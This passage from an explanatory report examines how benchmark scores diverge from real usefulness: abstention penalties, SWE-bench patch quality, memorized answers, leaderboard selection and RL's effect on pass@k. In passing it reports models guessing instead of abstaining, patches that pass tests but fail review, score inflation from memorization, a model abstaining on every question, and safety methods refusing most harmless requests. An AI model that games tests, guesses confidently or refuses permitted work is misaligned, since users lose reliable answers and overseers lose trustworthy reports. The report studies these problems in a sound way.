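| 0.90 | 87.6% | 10.3% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changed almost nothing, because the average rating fell between those values on fewer than 1% of questions. A developer who set the threshold to 0.80, expecting that rating to represent a meaningful level of confidence, would have had very little control over the results.

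The strictest setting also withheld many good answers. It left about 12% of questions unanswered, but the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by only about 4 percentage points. Şenol classes 69% of these abstentions as lost value. Whether the setting is too cautious depends on how much harm errors do. It is better than always answering once a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

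### AA-Omniscience

The best-known test that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed or revised ambiguous ones. The team also tried the questions on models from several laboratories to make sure they were hard enough.

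Models answer without search or other tools, and the instructions tell them that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm reports three numbers:

- accuracy
- a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, equivalent to a penalty of 1
- a "hallucination rate", the share of non-correct responses that are wrong, which is 60% for Model A and 11% for Model B.

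"Guessing rate" is a clearer name for the last of these, because it doesn't show how many falsehoods a user will meet.

The results at launch in November 2025 show how differently the three can rank models. The net scores marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
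| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) notes that Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score of the 36 models because it was close to the top on accuracy and guessed less than its rivals. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest guessing rate but still gave more wrong answers than right ones, because it could answer so few questions correctly. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

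The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with those from 2025. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at three effort settings takes the top three places for both accuracy and net score. At maximum effort it gets 79% right and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. It therefore guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly.

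Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, have the lowest guessing rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. No model has both one of the three highest accuracies and one of the three lowest guessing rates. No Gemini 4 model has a net score above 64, so the two with a 4% guessing rate can't have an accuracy above about 66%.

Which of these models is more useful again depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2 would score about 43 on the same answers. A model with a 4% guessing rate would beat that if it got only half the questions right. But Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty, so a buyer for whom errors are very harmful should test it with those instructions before rejecting it.

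Developers could train on the 10% of the original questions that the firm has published, but there is little sign that they have. When v1.1 came out, net scores on public and private questions were almost identical across 86 models.

### Training models to abstain

If the score can discourage abstention, a different reward during training should encourage it. In January 2026, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, using reinforcement learning on two small open models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options plus "I don't know". A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and the team varied the reward for abstaining, r. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

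| Model and reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained, can't abstain | – | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Qwen, −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| Qwen, 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |
| Granite, untrained, can't abstain | – | 46.8% | 53.2% | – |
| Granite, −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite, 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% |
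| Granite, 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With a reward of −0.5, neither model abstained, which makes sense because a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing.

At 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 22 percentage points and its right answers by almost 20. The percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones barely improved, from 35 to about 38. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points instead of 1, the same change would raise the score from −30 to 17. This kind of training is very useful to someone for whom errors do serious harm, but of little use to someone who weighs right and wrong answers equally.

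Granite stopped answering altogether. Under that reward, a model that always abstains earns 0.30 per question, only slightly less than the 0.32 that the more selective version in the row above would have earned. A model that is right less than half the time and can't reliably pick out its good answers gains little by answering. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but the largest changes are too big to be chance.

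On open-ended math problems, the same method did not get Granite to abstain at all. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model tries, and before training Granite abstained on only 0.03% of problems, so it almost never received the reward for abstaining. The team then taught the model to abstain first, by training it on examples in which a random 30% of the correct answers had been replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong, which was half as many wrong answers as the untrained model gave. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone got 66% right and 34% wrong. Teaching abstention first therefore removed 31 points of right answers and only 8 points of wrong ones, so most of the answers the model withheld would have been right.

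A separate checker may work better. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers unchanged and trained a second component to predict which ones were correct. They compared it with a filter that used the original model's confidence, adjusted to match its past success rate. On a set of trivia questions with a threshold of 0.65, the error rate among answers was 23% with the filter and 16% with the trained checker. This is a real improvement in the curve, because both systems answered about 40% of the questions.

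The improvement only partly carried over to a second set of questions. The checker still beat the filter on average on that set, but 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Terven and colleagues also tried several ways of training the model itself to abstain, but the results varied too much between training runs to support a conclusion.

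### Should existing benchmarks penalize errors?

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much. A developer who makes a model more honest about uncertainty may score higher on one such test but lower on every accuracy benchmark that customers look at. They therefore want the mainstream benchmarks to include stated penalties for wrong answers.

Their 2026 experiment supports the part of the argument about incentives. They added a safeguard to four leading models of the time, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This lowered the accuracy of all four on SimpleQA. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the safeguard. But GPT-5's share of wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, and when one point was deducted for each wrong answer, all four models scored higher with the safeguard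 than without it.

It is less clear how much the usual benchmarks contribute to hallucination. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored below its predecessor on SimpleQA, so developers sometimes accept lower accuracy. Scores that penalize wrong answers are also reaching prominent rankings. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its main index of model intelligence.

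One objection is that no single penalty suits every use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. Stating the penalty and testing at several levels largely answers this, because a good model can adjust to each. But Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. A model could learn to abstain when given a scoring rule and keep guessing in ordinary conversation, so it still matters how often the model says "I don't know" to questions with no stated rule.

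Penalties could also produce models that abstain too much, as Granite did, so it makes sense to publish coverage next to any penalized score. But that risk is a weak reason to keep giving wrong answers the same score as abstentions, because doing so encourages guessing just as strongly as penalties encourage abstaining.

Poor confidence estimates are a more serious obstacle. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. The scoring rule doesn't require a model to state its confidence, but to do well, the model must be able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. A penalty can expose a weakness in this ability and give developers a reason to work on it, but the training experiments show that a penalty alone doesn't fix it.

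Penalties also make grading mistakes affect the score more. When a grader marks a right answer wrong, the model loses 1 point under ordinary accuracy and 4 points with a penalty of 3. Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 responses that their automatic grader had marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. They had not chosen the sample to represent all responses, so the overall error rate may be much lower. Benchmark designers should still check their grader before adopting a high penalty.

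The case for penalties is strongest for factual questions, where a user often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. It is weaker for programming, although Kalai and colleagues want to include a major coding benchmark. Artificial Analysis points out that attempting a new software feature can be useful even if the attempt might not work. If a failed attempt would be caught within a minute by the programmer's own tests, it does little more harm than an abstention, and a penalty close to zero is about right.

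## Checking progress on a benchmark that steers development

Developers of language models use benchmark scores both to describe their models and to decide what to build next. This creates pressure to raise scores, which can then rise much faster than the models' usefulness. That gap alone doesn't show that anything got worse, because the benchmark may never have measured the quality the models lack, or selection and leaked answers may have inflated the scores. Each explanation needs its own evidence. In coding, researchers have found a large gap between test scores and usefulness, but they haven't shown that pressure to raise scores made the code worse.

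### How a score comes to guide decisions

A company can raise its score on a coding benchmark without training on the benchmark itself. Its engineers can add training data that resembles the benchmark's tasks, use reinforcement learning to reward code that passes similar tests, and release whichever candidate model scores highest.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), development typically ends with several candidate models that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks, and a clear lead on a prominent leaderboard can settle which one the company releases.

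SWE-bench Verified is an influential benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes that fixes the problem. Hidden tests then check that the patch works and doesn't break the rest of the software. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the score became a standard part of leading model announcements after the benchmark was released in August 2024.

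### Three reasons a gain may not carry over

| Explanation | What happened to the other quality | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | The score never included it, so it may have stayed the same or improved more slowly | Experts find faults that the tests miss, but no more of them than in earlier versions |
| Inflation | Nothing, because the score overstates the gain | The gain shrinks on new, unpublished tasks or in a fresh round of votes |
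| Displacement | It fell because developers pushed the score up | It falls on the same tasks as training continues, and recovers when developers undo the change |

Only displacement is a hidden cost in the sense used here. Guessing on knowledge tests is an example.

Several of these explanations can apply at once. Suppose a coding model's score rises from 50% to 70%, but on new tasks the newer version gets 60% and the older one still gets 50%. Then half of the gain is inflation. If the share of tasks with a patch good enough for real use rises from 30% to 33%, the benchmark lacks coverage, but users are slightly better off. If that share falls to 25%, something may have been displaced, and the company should find out which change caused the fall.

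### Patches that pass the tests but not a review

In March 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests would be accepted in practice. Four active *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the patches covered 95 of its 500 tasks. The models that wrote the patches were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch.

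Maintainers can disagree about good work, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model scores 100% if maintainers accept its patches as often as the human ones. A model with a 25% acceptance rate has an adjusted rate of about 37%.

The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after the adjustment for their strictness with human work. The gap was similar under a looser standard that counted any patch more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

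Some rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. The tests therefore miss some plain errors as well as style problems.

The evidence on trends is much weaker. The acceptance rate rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the true difference could be zero. When METR looked only at models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance seemed to rise faster than the test score.

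Even a widening gap would not show that code quality fell, because both measures can rise while the gap widens. METR also made rough estimates of the longest tasks, measured by how long a person would need, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this length rose from 4 to 50 minutes by the tests and from 2 to 8 minutes by the maintainers' standard. The step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, which is the opposite of displacement. GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models, but the two companies' models differ in too many ways to attribute this to pressure to raise test scores.

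A fall in the share of passing patches that maintainers accept would also be ambiguous. Suppose an old model passes the tests on 40 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would accept 20 of those patches. A new model passes on 60, and maintainers would accept 27. The share drops from 50% to 45%, yet the new model produces seven more usable patches. It now passes the tests on harder tasks, where a good patch is harder to write.

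METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewer the way a human contributor normally would, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study is also from 2025.

### Flawed tests and leaked answers

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, when the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. The tests or the description had serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with one particular name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

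Flaws like these lower the score of a model that solves the stated problem, but a model trained on the original fix can still pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three reproduced specific details of some tasks or their original fixes. Once a model can do most of the sound tasks, much of the possible further gain is on tasks where having memorized the answer helps. OpenAI concluded that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

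OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were not broken, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks.

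Some of these passes are explained by tests that check too little, which an incomplete fix can pass. The agents put 4.1% of all tasks in this category, and the human reviewers put 9.4% there. Even if the model passed all the tasks in this category, it must also have passed some with other faults, such as overly strict tests, by inferring, guessing or remembering what the tests checked for.

These audits are good evidence of missing coverage and inflation, but they don't show displacement. Training a model with similar tests as rewards might teach it to add features nobody requested, but finding out would require comparing models trained with and without the flawed tests.

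### Whether agents' code is harder to build on

A patch can pass both tests and review and still reduce *maintainability*, which is how easily people or AI agents can modify the code later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested maintainability directly, using 1,377 tasks from four coding benchmarks.

They removed the contents of the functions each task involved and had an AI agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the tests for the original behavior and didn't already solve the benchmark's task. The agent then attempted that task twice, once from its own rewrite and once from the original human code. Because the agent, the task and the final tests were the same, any consistent difference should come from the starting code.

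Agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 did slightly better with agent-written code on two of the benchmarks. The largest gain, 6.2 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, amounts to one task out of 16.

Changes the agent made to how the code checks its inputs or handles errors predicted the difference better than standard measures of code complexity, which didn't explain it. For example, the agent's code might return an empty value where the human code would stop with an error. Both versions pass the existing tests, but a later change may depend on the original behavior.

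Leaked answers could account for part of the effect. The human code comes from the project's real history, and OpenAI found that models remember some of the real fixes, which would fit the human code better than an agent's rewrite. Comparing agents with people also can't show whether agents' code became less maintainable as their test scores rose.

Records from real projects are more reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project) made between December 2024 and July 2025. Within 90 days, projects had undone 11.5% of the human changes they accepted, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent. The rates for three other agents were too close to the human rate to tell apart. No agent's code needed measurably more follow-up work per changed line than human code.

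This is compatible with METR's findings, because only changes that maintainers had accepted could count as undone. Projects accepted about 83% of Codex's pull requests and 54% of Devin's, so they had already rejected much of the work they didn't want. People also choose which tasks to give an agent and may keep the difficult ones for themselves. In addition, 90 days is a short time for maintenance problems to appear.

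Maintainers' acceptance of a change is an imperfect measure of its quality. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 accepted changes that agents had made to speed up software. Eighteen delivered the claimed speedup, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software handled inputs that the tests didn't cover. Acceptance rates rose from about a third to 70% as an agent built up a record in a project. A developer who trained agents on maintainers' decisions instead of test scores would therefore be using a broader metric, but it would partly reward an agent's reputation.

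### Twenty-seven tries at a leaderboard

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard in one month.

The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If a company submitted 27 identical copies with that margin, the best would on average score a little over 20 points above its true level.

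Meta's versions presumably differed, so choosing the top scorer would also have picked up real differences in how much voters liked them. Even a gain that held up in a new round of votes could come with a loss elsewhere, for example if voters preferred a version because it flattered them. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private versions' scores, so they can't say how much Meta gained. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the test with identical copies doesn't depend on trusting their motives.

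The researchers also tested the effect of training on the leaderboard's own data. They trained three copies of a model for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Chatbot Arena. On a test made from Arena prompts, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against a fixed rival, respectively. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

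With a fixed amount of training, Arena examples replace others, so the MMLU loss could be displacement. But the loss was small, and it was larger with 30% Arena data than with 70%, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off. Each mixture was trained only once, so the loss might not recur. The experiment is better evidence that the gain on Arena prompts didn't transfer to general knowledge.

### One attempt against many

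Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems or programs with tests, is a stronger candidate for displacement. It makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but may reduce the number of different problems the model can solve given many attempts.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

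1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose Model A solves each of ten problems 30% of the time, while Model B solves five of them 90% of the time and never solves the other five.

| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 51% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 76% | 50% |
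| 16 | 99.7% | 50% |

B is better for someone who asks once and uses the answer, while A is better for someone who can run many attempts and check them automatically, for example with reliable software tests. A user who can't recognize the right answer gains much less from A's extra coverage.

Training can turn a model like A into one like B. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts on average. It has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but only a 4% chance in the eight attempts it might get during training. The approach that solves it is therefore rarely rewarded, while approaches that are rewarded on other problems become more common on all problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the model converges on a wrong approach before training has sampled the rare correct one.

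In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in math, coding and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition-level math problems and tested it on 821 others throughout training.

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts | Points lost at 256 per point gained at 1, since the previous row |
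|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | – |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 0.05 |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 0.85 |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 2.25 |

The first 150 steps raised one-attempt success by 15 points and barely lowered coverage. Over the last 150, coverage at 256 attempts fell by more than two points for each point gained in one-attempt success. The coding studies lack this kind of evidence, which tracks a single model on the same problems under increasing optimization pressure.

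However, some of the loss was avoidable. Yue and colleagues also trained the same starting model with other reinforcement learning methods. One of them, Reinforce++, reached 28.0% at one attempt and 69.7% at 256. That nearly matches the one-attempt score in the last row of the table, without losing any coverage relative to the untrained model. The model in the last row was therefore well short of the frontier.

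Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the same problems. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised average success on one attempt from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered success within 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%, a loss more than 11 times the gain. Stopping after five passes would have avoided nearly all of that loss.

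They also explain why much of this training can't widen coverage. If a model solves a problem once in every eight attempts, it is practically certain to solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem can't improve success at 256 attempts. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, success at 256 attempts rose above the untrained model's on difficult tests.

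### Does this training add any new ability?

Yue and colleagues argued that the training they studied makes existing abilities more reliable without creating fundamentally new ones. Their starting model solved 23 of 30 competition problems when given many attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for easier problems. After training, a small model solved 29 problems it had previously got wrong, but the untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

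One objection is that allowing many attempts rewards lucky guesses. If the answer is a small whole number and each guess has a 1% chance of being right, 256 guesses have a 92% chance of including a right one. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, therefore prefer to count the problems that a model solves in at least a minimum share of attempts. With a minimum of 20%, Model A covers all ten problems and Model B covers five. At 50%, A covers none and B still covers five.

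Luck doesn't seem to explain all of the untrained model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to problems it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems and five of six competition problems, they found at least one solution with correct reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

A fall in the total can also hide new abilities. Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems during training and found that some became solvable but more stopped being solvable. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that trained models could still solve about 93–99% of the problems the original models could solve, and that at most 2% of the problems they solved were new. But after prolonged training, one model solved 48 problems, most of them outside math, that its original never solved within the attempts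 allowed.

Results also depend on the model and the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on competition math, a trained 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its original version when both were given enough attempts, but a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, training models from two families and allowing up to 1,024 attempts. Most often, training raised success at one attempt and lowered it at 1,024. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training a model on math raised its one-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and its success at 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The original model rarely solved that task, so its success at 1,024 attempts had less room to fall.

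In another comparison, one model answered each question 16 times before training and 16 times after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Those strategies may have been rare in the original model rather than new, but the trained model wasn't only repeating its most common approach.

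This training therefore often reduces coverage, but the loss isn't inevitable. Developers can reduce it by changing the method or the problems, or by stopping earlier. The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about the largest commercial systems. Anyone who plans to run many attempts per problem should measure the success rate with that many attempts before and after training, because the one-attempt score doesn't show whether coverage rose or fell.

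### Testing code quality and readable reasoning the same way

To run the same kind of test on code quality, a developer could save several versions of a model during one training run and have maintainers review the patches without knowing which version wrote each one. If maintainers accepted steadily fewer patches for the same tasks as training continued, while test scores rose, that would be good evidence of displacement.

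The test would have to be large. If maintainers' verdicts on two versions differ for 20% of tasks, detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 45% takes about 620 tasks, each reviewed twice, by the formula for shared questions given earlier. METR's study covered 95 tasks. A developer might reduce the cost by using AI reviewers, after checking their verdicts against maintainers' separately for each version.

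Capability scores also don't measure whether people can follow a model's written reasoning, which they may rely on to catch mistakes or bad intentions. A benchmark that checks only final answers scores an answer the same whether the explanation is clear, misleading or missing. Training for higher scores could therefore make reasoning harder to read without anyone noticing. Developers could test for this by planting errors in the reasoning of successive versions of the model and measuring how often reviewers find them.

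## Choosing how to report and optimize both quantities

A company that has measured both the reported metric and the linked quantity still has to choose an operating point. It can publish both numbers at one operating point, publish the whole curve, set a floor for one number and maximize the other, combine them in a weighted score, or optimize the reported metric less strongly. These options can lead to different choices from the same data.

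### Five rules, five winners

Suppose a company is choosing among five configurations of an AI assistant that answers support tickets. Speed is the reported metric and accuracy is the linked quantity. The figures are invented.

| Configuration | Tickets per hour, per server | Answers correct | Accuracy points lost per extra ticket an hour, since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 96% | – |
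| Q | 60 | 94% | 0.1 |
| R | 70 | 88% | 0.6 |
| S | 90 | 84% | 0.2 |
| T | 100 | 70% | 1.4 |

No configuration beats another on both counts, so all five are on the trade-off frontier. A company that looks only at speed will pick T.

If the company compares both numbers at the load it expects, say 60 tickets an hour per server, Q wins, because P can't keep up and the other three are less accurate. This comparison takes the least work, and it suits a buyer whose load matches the test. At 80 tickets an hour, S would win.

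Publishing the whole curve produces no single winner. A bank might choose P, while a games studio might choose S. This works well when users have different needs and can choose their own setting, but it doesn't give the company's engineers a single target.

With a floor of 85% accuracy, the fastest acceptable configuration is R. A floor makes sense when worse service would be unacceptable at any speed. MLPerf's accuracy requirements are floors, and goodput sets similar limits on delay. However, accuracy above the floor doesn't improve a configuration's ranking.

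A weighted score might give half a point for each ticket per hour and one point for each percentage point of accuracy. S then wins with 129, ahead of Q with 124 and R with 123. A weighted score is suitable when a gain in one quantity can make up for a loss in the other and someone is willing to defend the weights.

Finally, the company could stop rewarding speed above 40 tickets an hour. Engineers who care about accuracy would then choose P. This is reasonable when nobody can measure accuracy well, but here the company would give up 20 tickets an hour to gain only two points of accuracy.

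### How a floor implies a weight

On a smooth frontier that bulges outward, every floor has a matching weight, which equals the exchange rate at the chosen point. In the earlier example, m² + q² can't exceed 100. If a company requires q to be at least 6 and maximizes m, it ends at m = 8 and q = 6. The exchange rate there is m/q, so a small increase in m would lower q by about 1.33 times as much.

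Now suppose the company drops the floor and maximizes

score = w × m + q

Each small increase in m adds w per unit to the weighted sum and subtracts the exchange rate. Raising m therefore increases the sum until the exchange rate, which rises along the frontier, reaches w. If w is 1.33, that happens at m = 8 and q = 6 again.

The inverse, 0.75, is how much m would rise for each unit of q given up if the managers lowered the floor slightly. Mathematicians call this rate a *Lagrange multiplier*. If the managers think a unit of q is worth only half a unit of m, their floor is too high.

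*Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to a system that passes some questions from a small model to a larger, more expensive one. The goal is to minimize cost while keeping the error rate at or below b. The method minimizes cost + λ × (error − b). Since b is fixed, this is the same as minimizing cost + λ × error, so λ sets how much extra cost is acceptable for a given reduction in error. Conversely, *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a fixed weight in its training reward acts as the multiplier of a limit. A developer who picks a weight therefore also picks a limit, usually without knowing what it is.

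A floor and a weight that produce the same result now will produce different results once the system improves. If better software raises the budget from 100 to 144, the floor keeps q at 6 and the whole gain goes to m, which rises to 10.4. With the weight, m rises to 9.6 and q to 7.2. A company that wants users to share in future improvements should use a weight or keep raising the floor.

### Points that no weighted score selects

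Configuration R won under the floor, but it can't win under any weighted score of the form w × speed + accuracy. R handles 10 more tickets an hour than Q but is 6 points less accurate, so it beats Q only if w is above 0.6. R is 4 points more accurate than S but handles 20 fewer tickets an hour, so it beats S only if w is below 0.2. As w increases, the winner changes from P to Q at 0.1, from Q to S at 0.33 and from S to T at 1.4.

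On a graph of speed against accuracy, combinations with the same score lie on a straight line. As the line moves outward, the last point it touches has the highest score. R lies in a dent behind the line from Q to S, so the last point touched is always Q or S. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, gives the general result. Positive weights always select a point on the frontier, but each point is guaranteed to have weights that select it only if the frontier has no dents. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for finding prompts that score well and use few tokens, searches the frontier directly for this reason.

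Choosing the configuration with the smallest worst shortfall can select R, which is 30 tickets an hour below the fastest configuration and 8 points below the most accurate. If each accuracy point counts as much as three tickets an hour, R's shortfalls are 30 and 24. Its worst shortfall is therefore 30, compared with 36 for S and 40 for Q. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) uses a similar rule to plan paths.

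Before choosing R, the company should check whether it can mix configurations. If two thirds of its servers run Q and one third run S, they average 70 tickets an hour with 89.7% of answers correct, which is as fast as R and more accurate. But some customers would get answers from S, so R is still the fastest choice for a company that won't use any configuration below 85%.

### The judgment inside an equal weighting

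A weight expresses a view about whose losses matter more, even when it is a neutral-looking one half. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, compared ways of making models resist jailbreaks. They ranked the methods by

score = λ × attack success rate + (1 − λ) × over-refusal rate

A lower score is better. They set the weight λ to 0.5 because they considered safety and usability equally important, and suggested 0.7 to 0.9 for high-risk uses such as healthcare and children's apps. The table gives their results for three methods on Mistral 7B. The scores for the higher weights were calculated from their published rates.

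| Method | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Score, λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' own | 12.2% | 21.0% | 16.6 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| CB | 9.3% | 37.5% | 23.4 | 17.7 | 12.1 |
| NPO | 5.3% | 68.3% | 36.8 | 24.2 | 11.6 |

At 0.9, NPO is the best of the methods they tested, and it refuses more than two thirds of the harmless requests. Their own method stops being the best at about 0.84, which is well inside the range they suggest for high-risk uses. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the best method at 0.9 refuses 57% of harmless requests.

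Equal weights also determine how many needless refusals count as much as one successful attack. If the test requests were typical and one request in 100 were an attack, the number would be 99. If one in 1,000 were an attack, it would be 999. The test requests aren't typical, so the true number is unknown. But Zhang and colleagues state their weight and publish both rates, so a reader who disagrees can redo the ranking.

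### Pairs, guardrails and plots

In a 1983 book quoted by the Leadership Library, Andrew Grove, who later became chief executive of Intel, gave the example of a company that starts measuring its inventory carefully and so drives it down, until it can't meet a change in demand without shortages. He recommended pairing indicators so that "both effect and counter-effect are measured". A measure of output needs to be paired with a measure of quality. The pair doesn't include a rule for weighing the two numbers, so it works when the person reading it has the authority and knowledge to weigh them.

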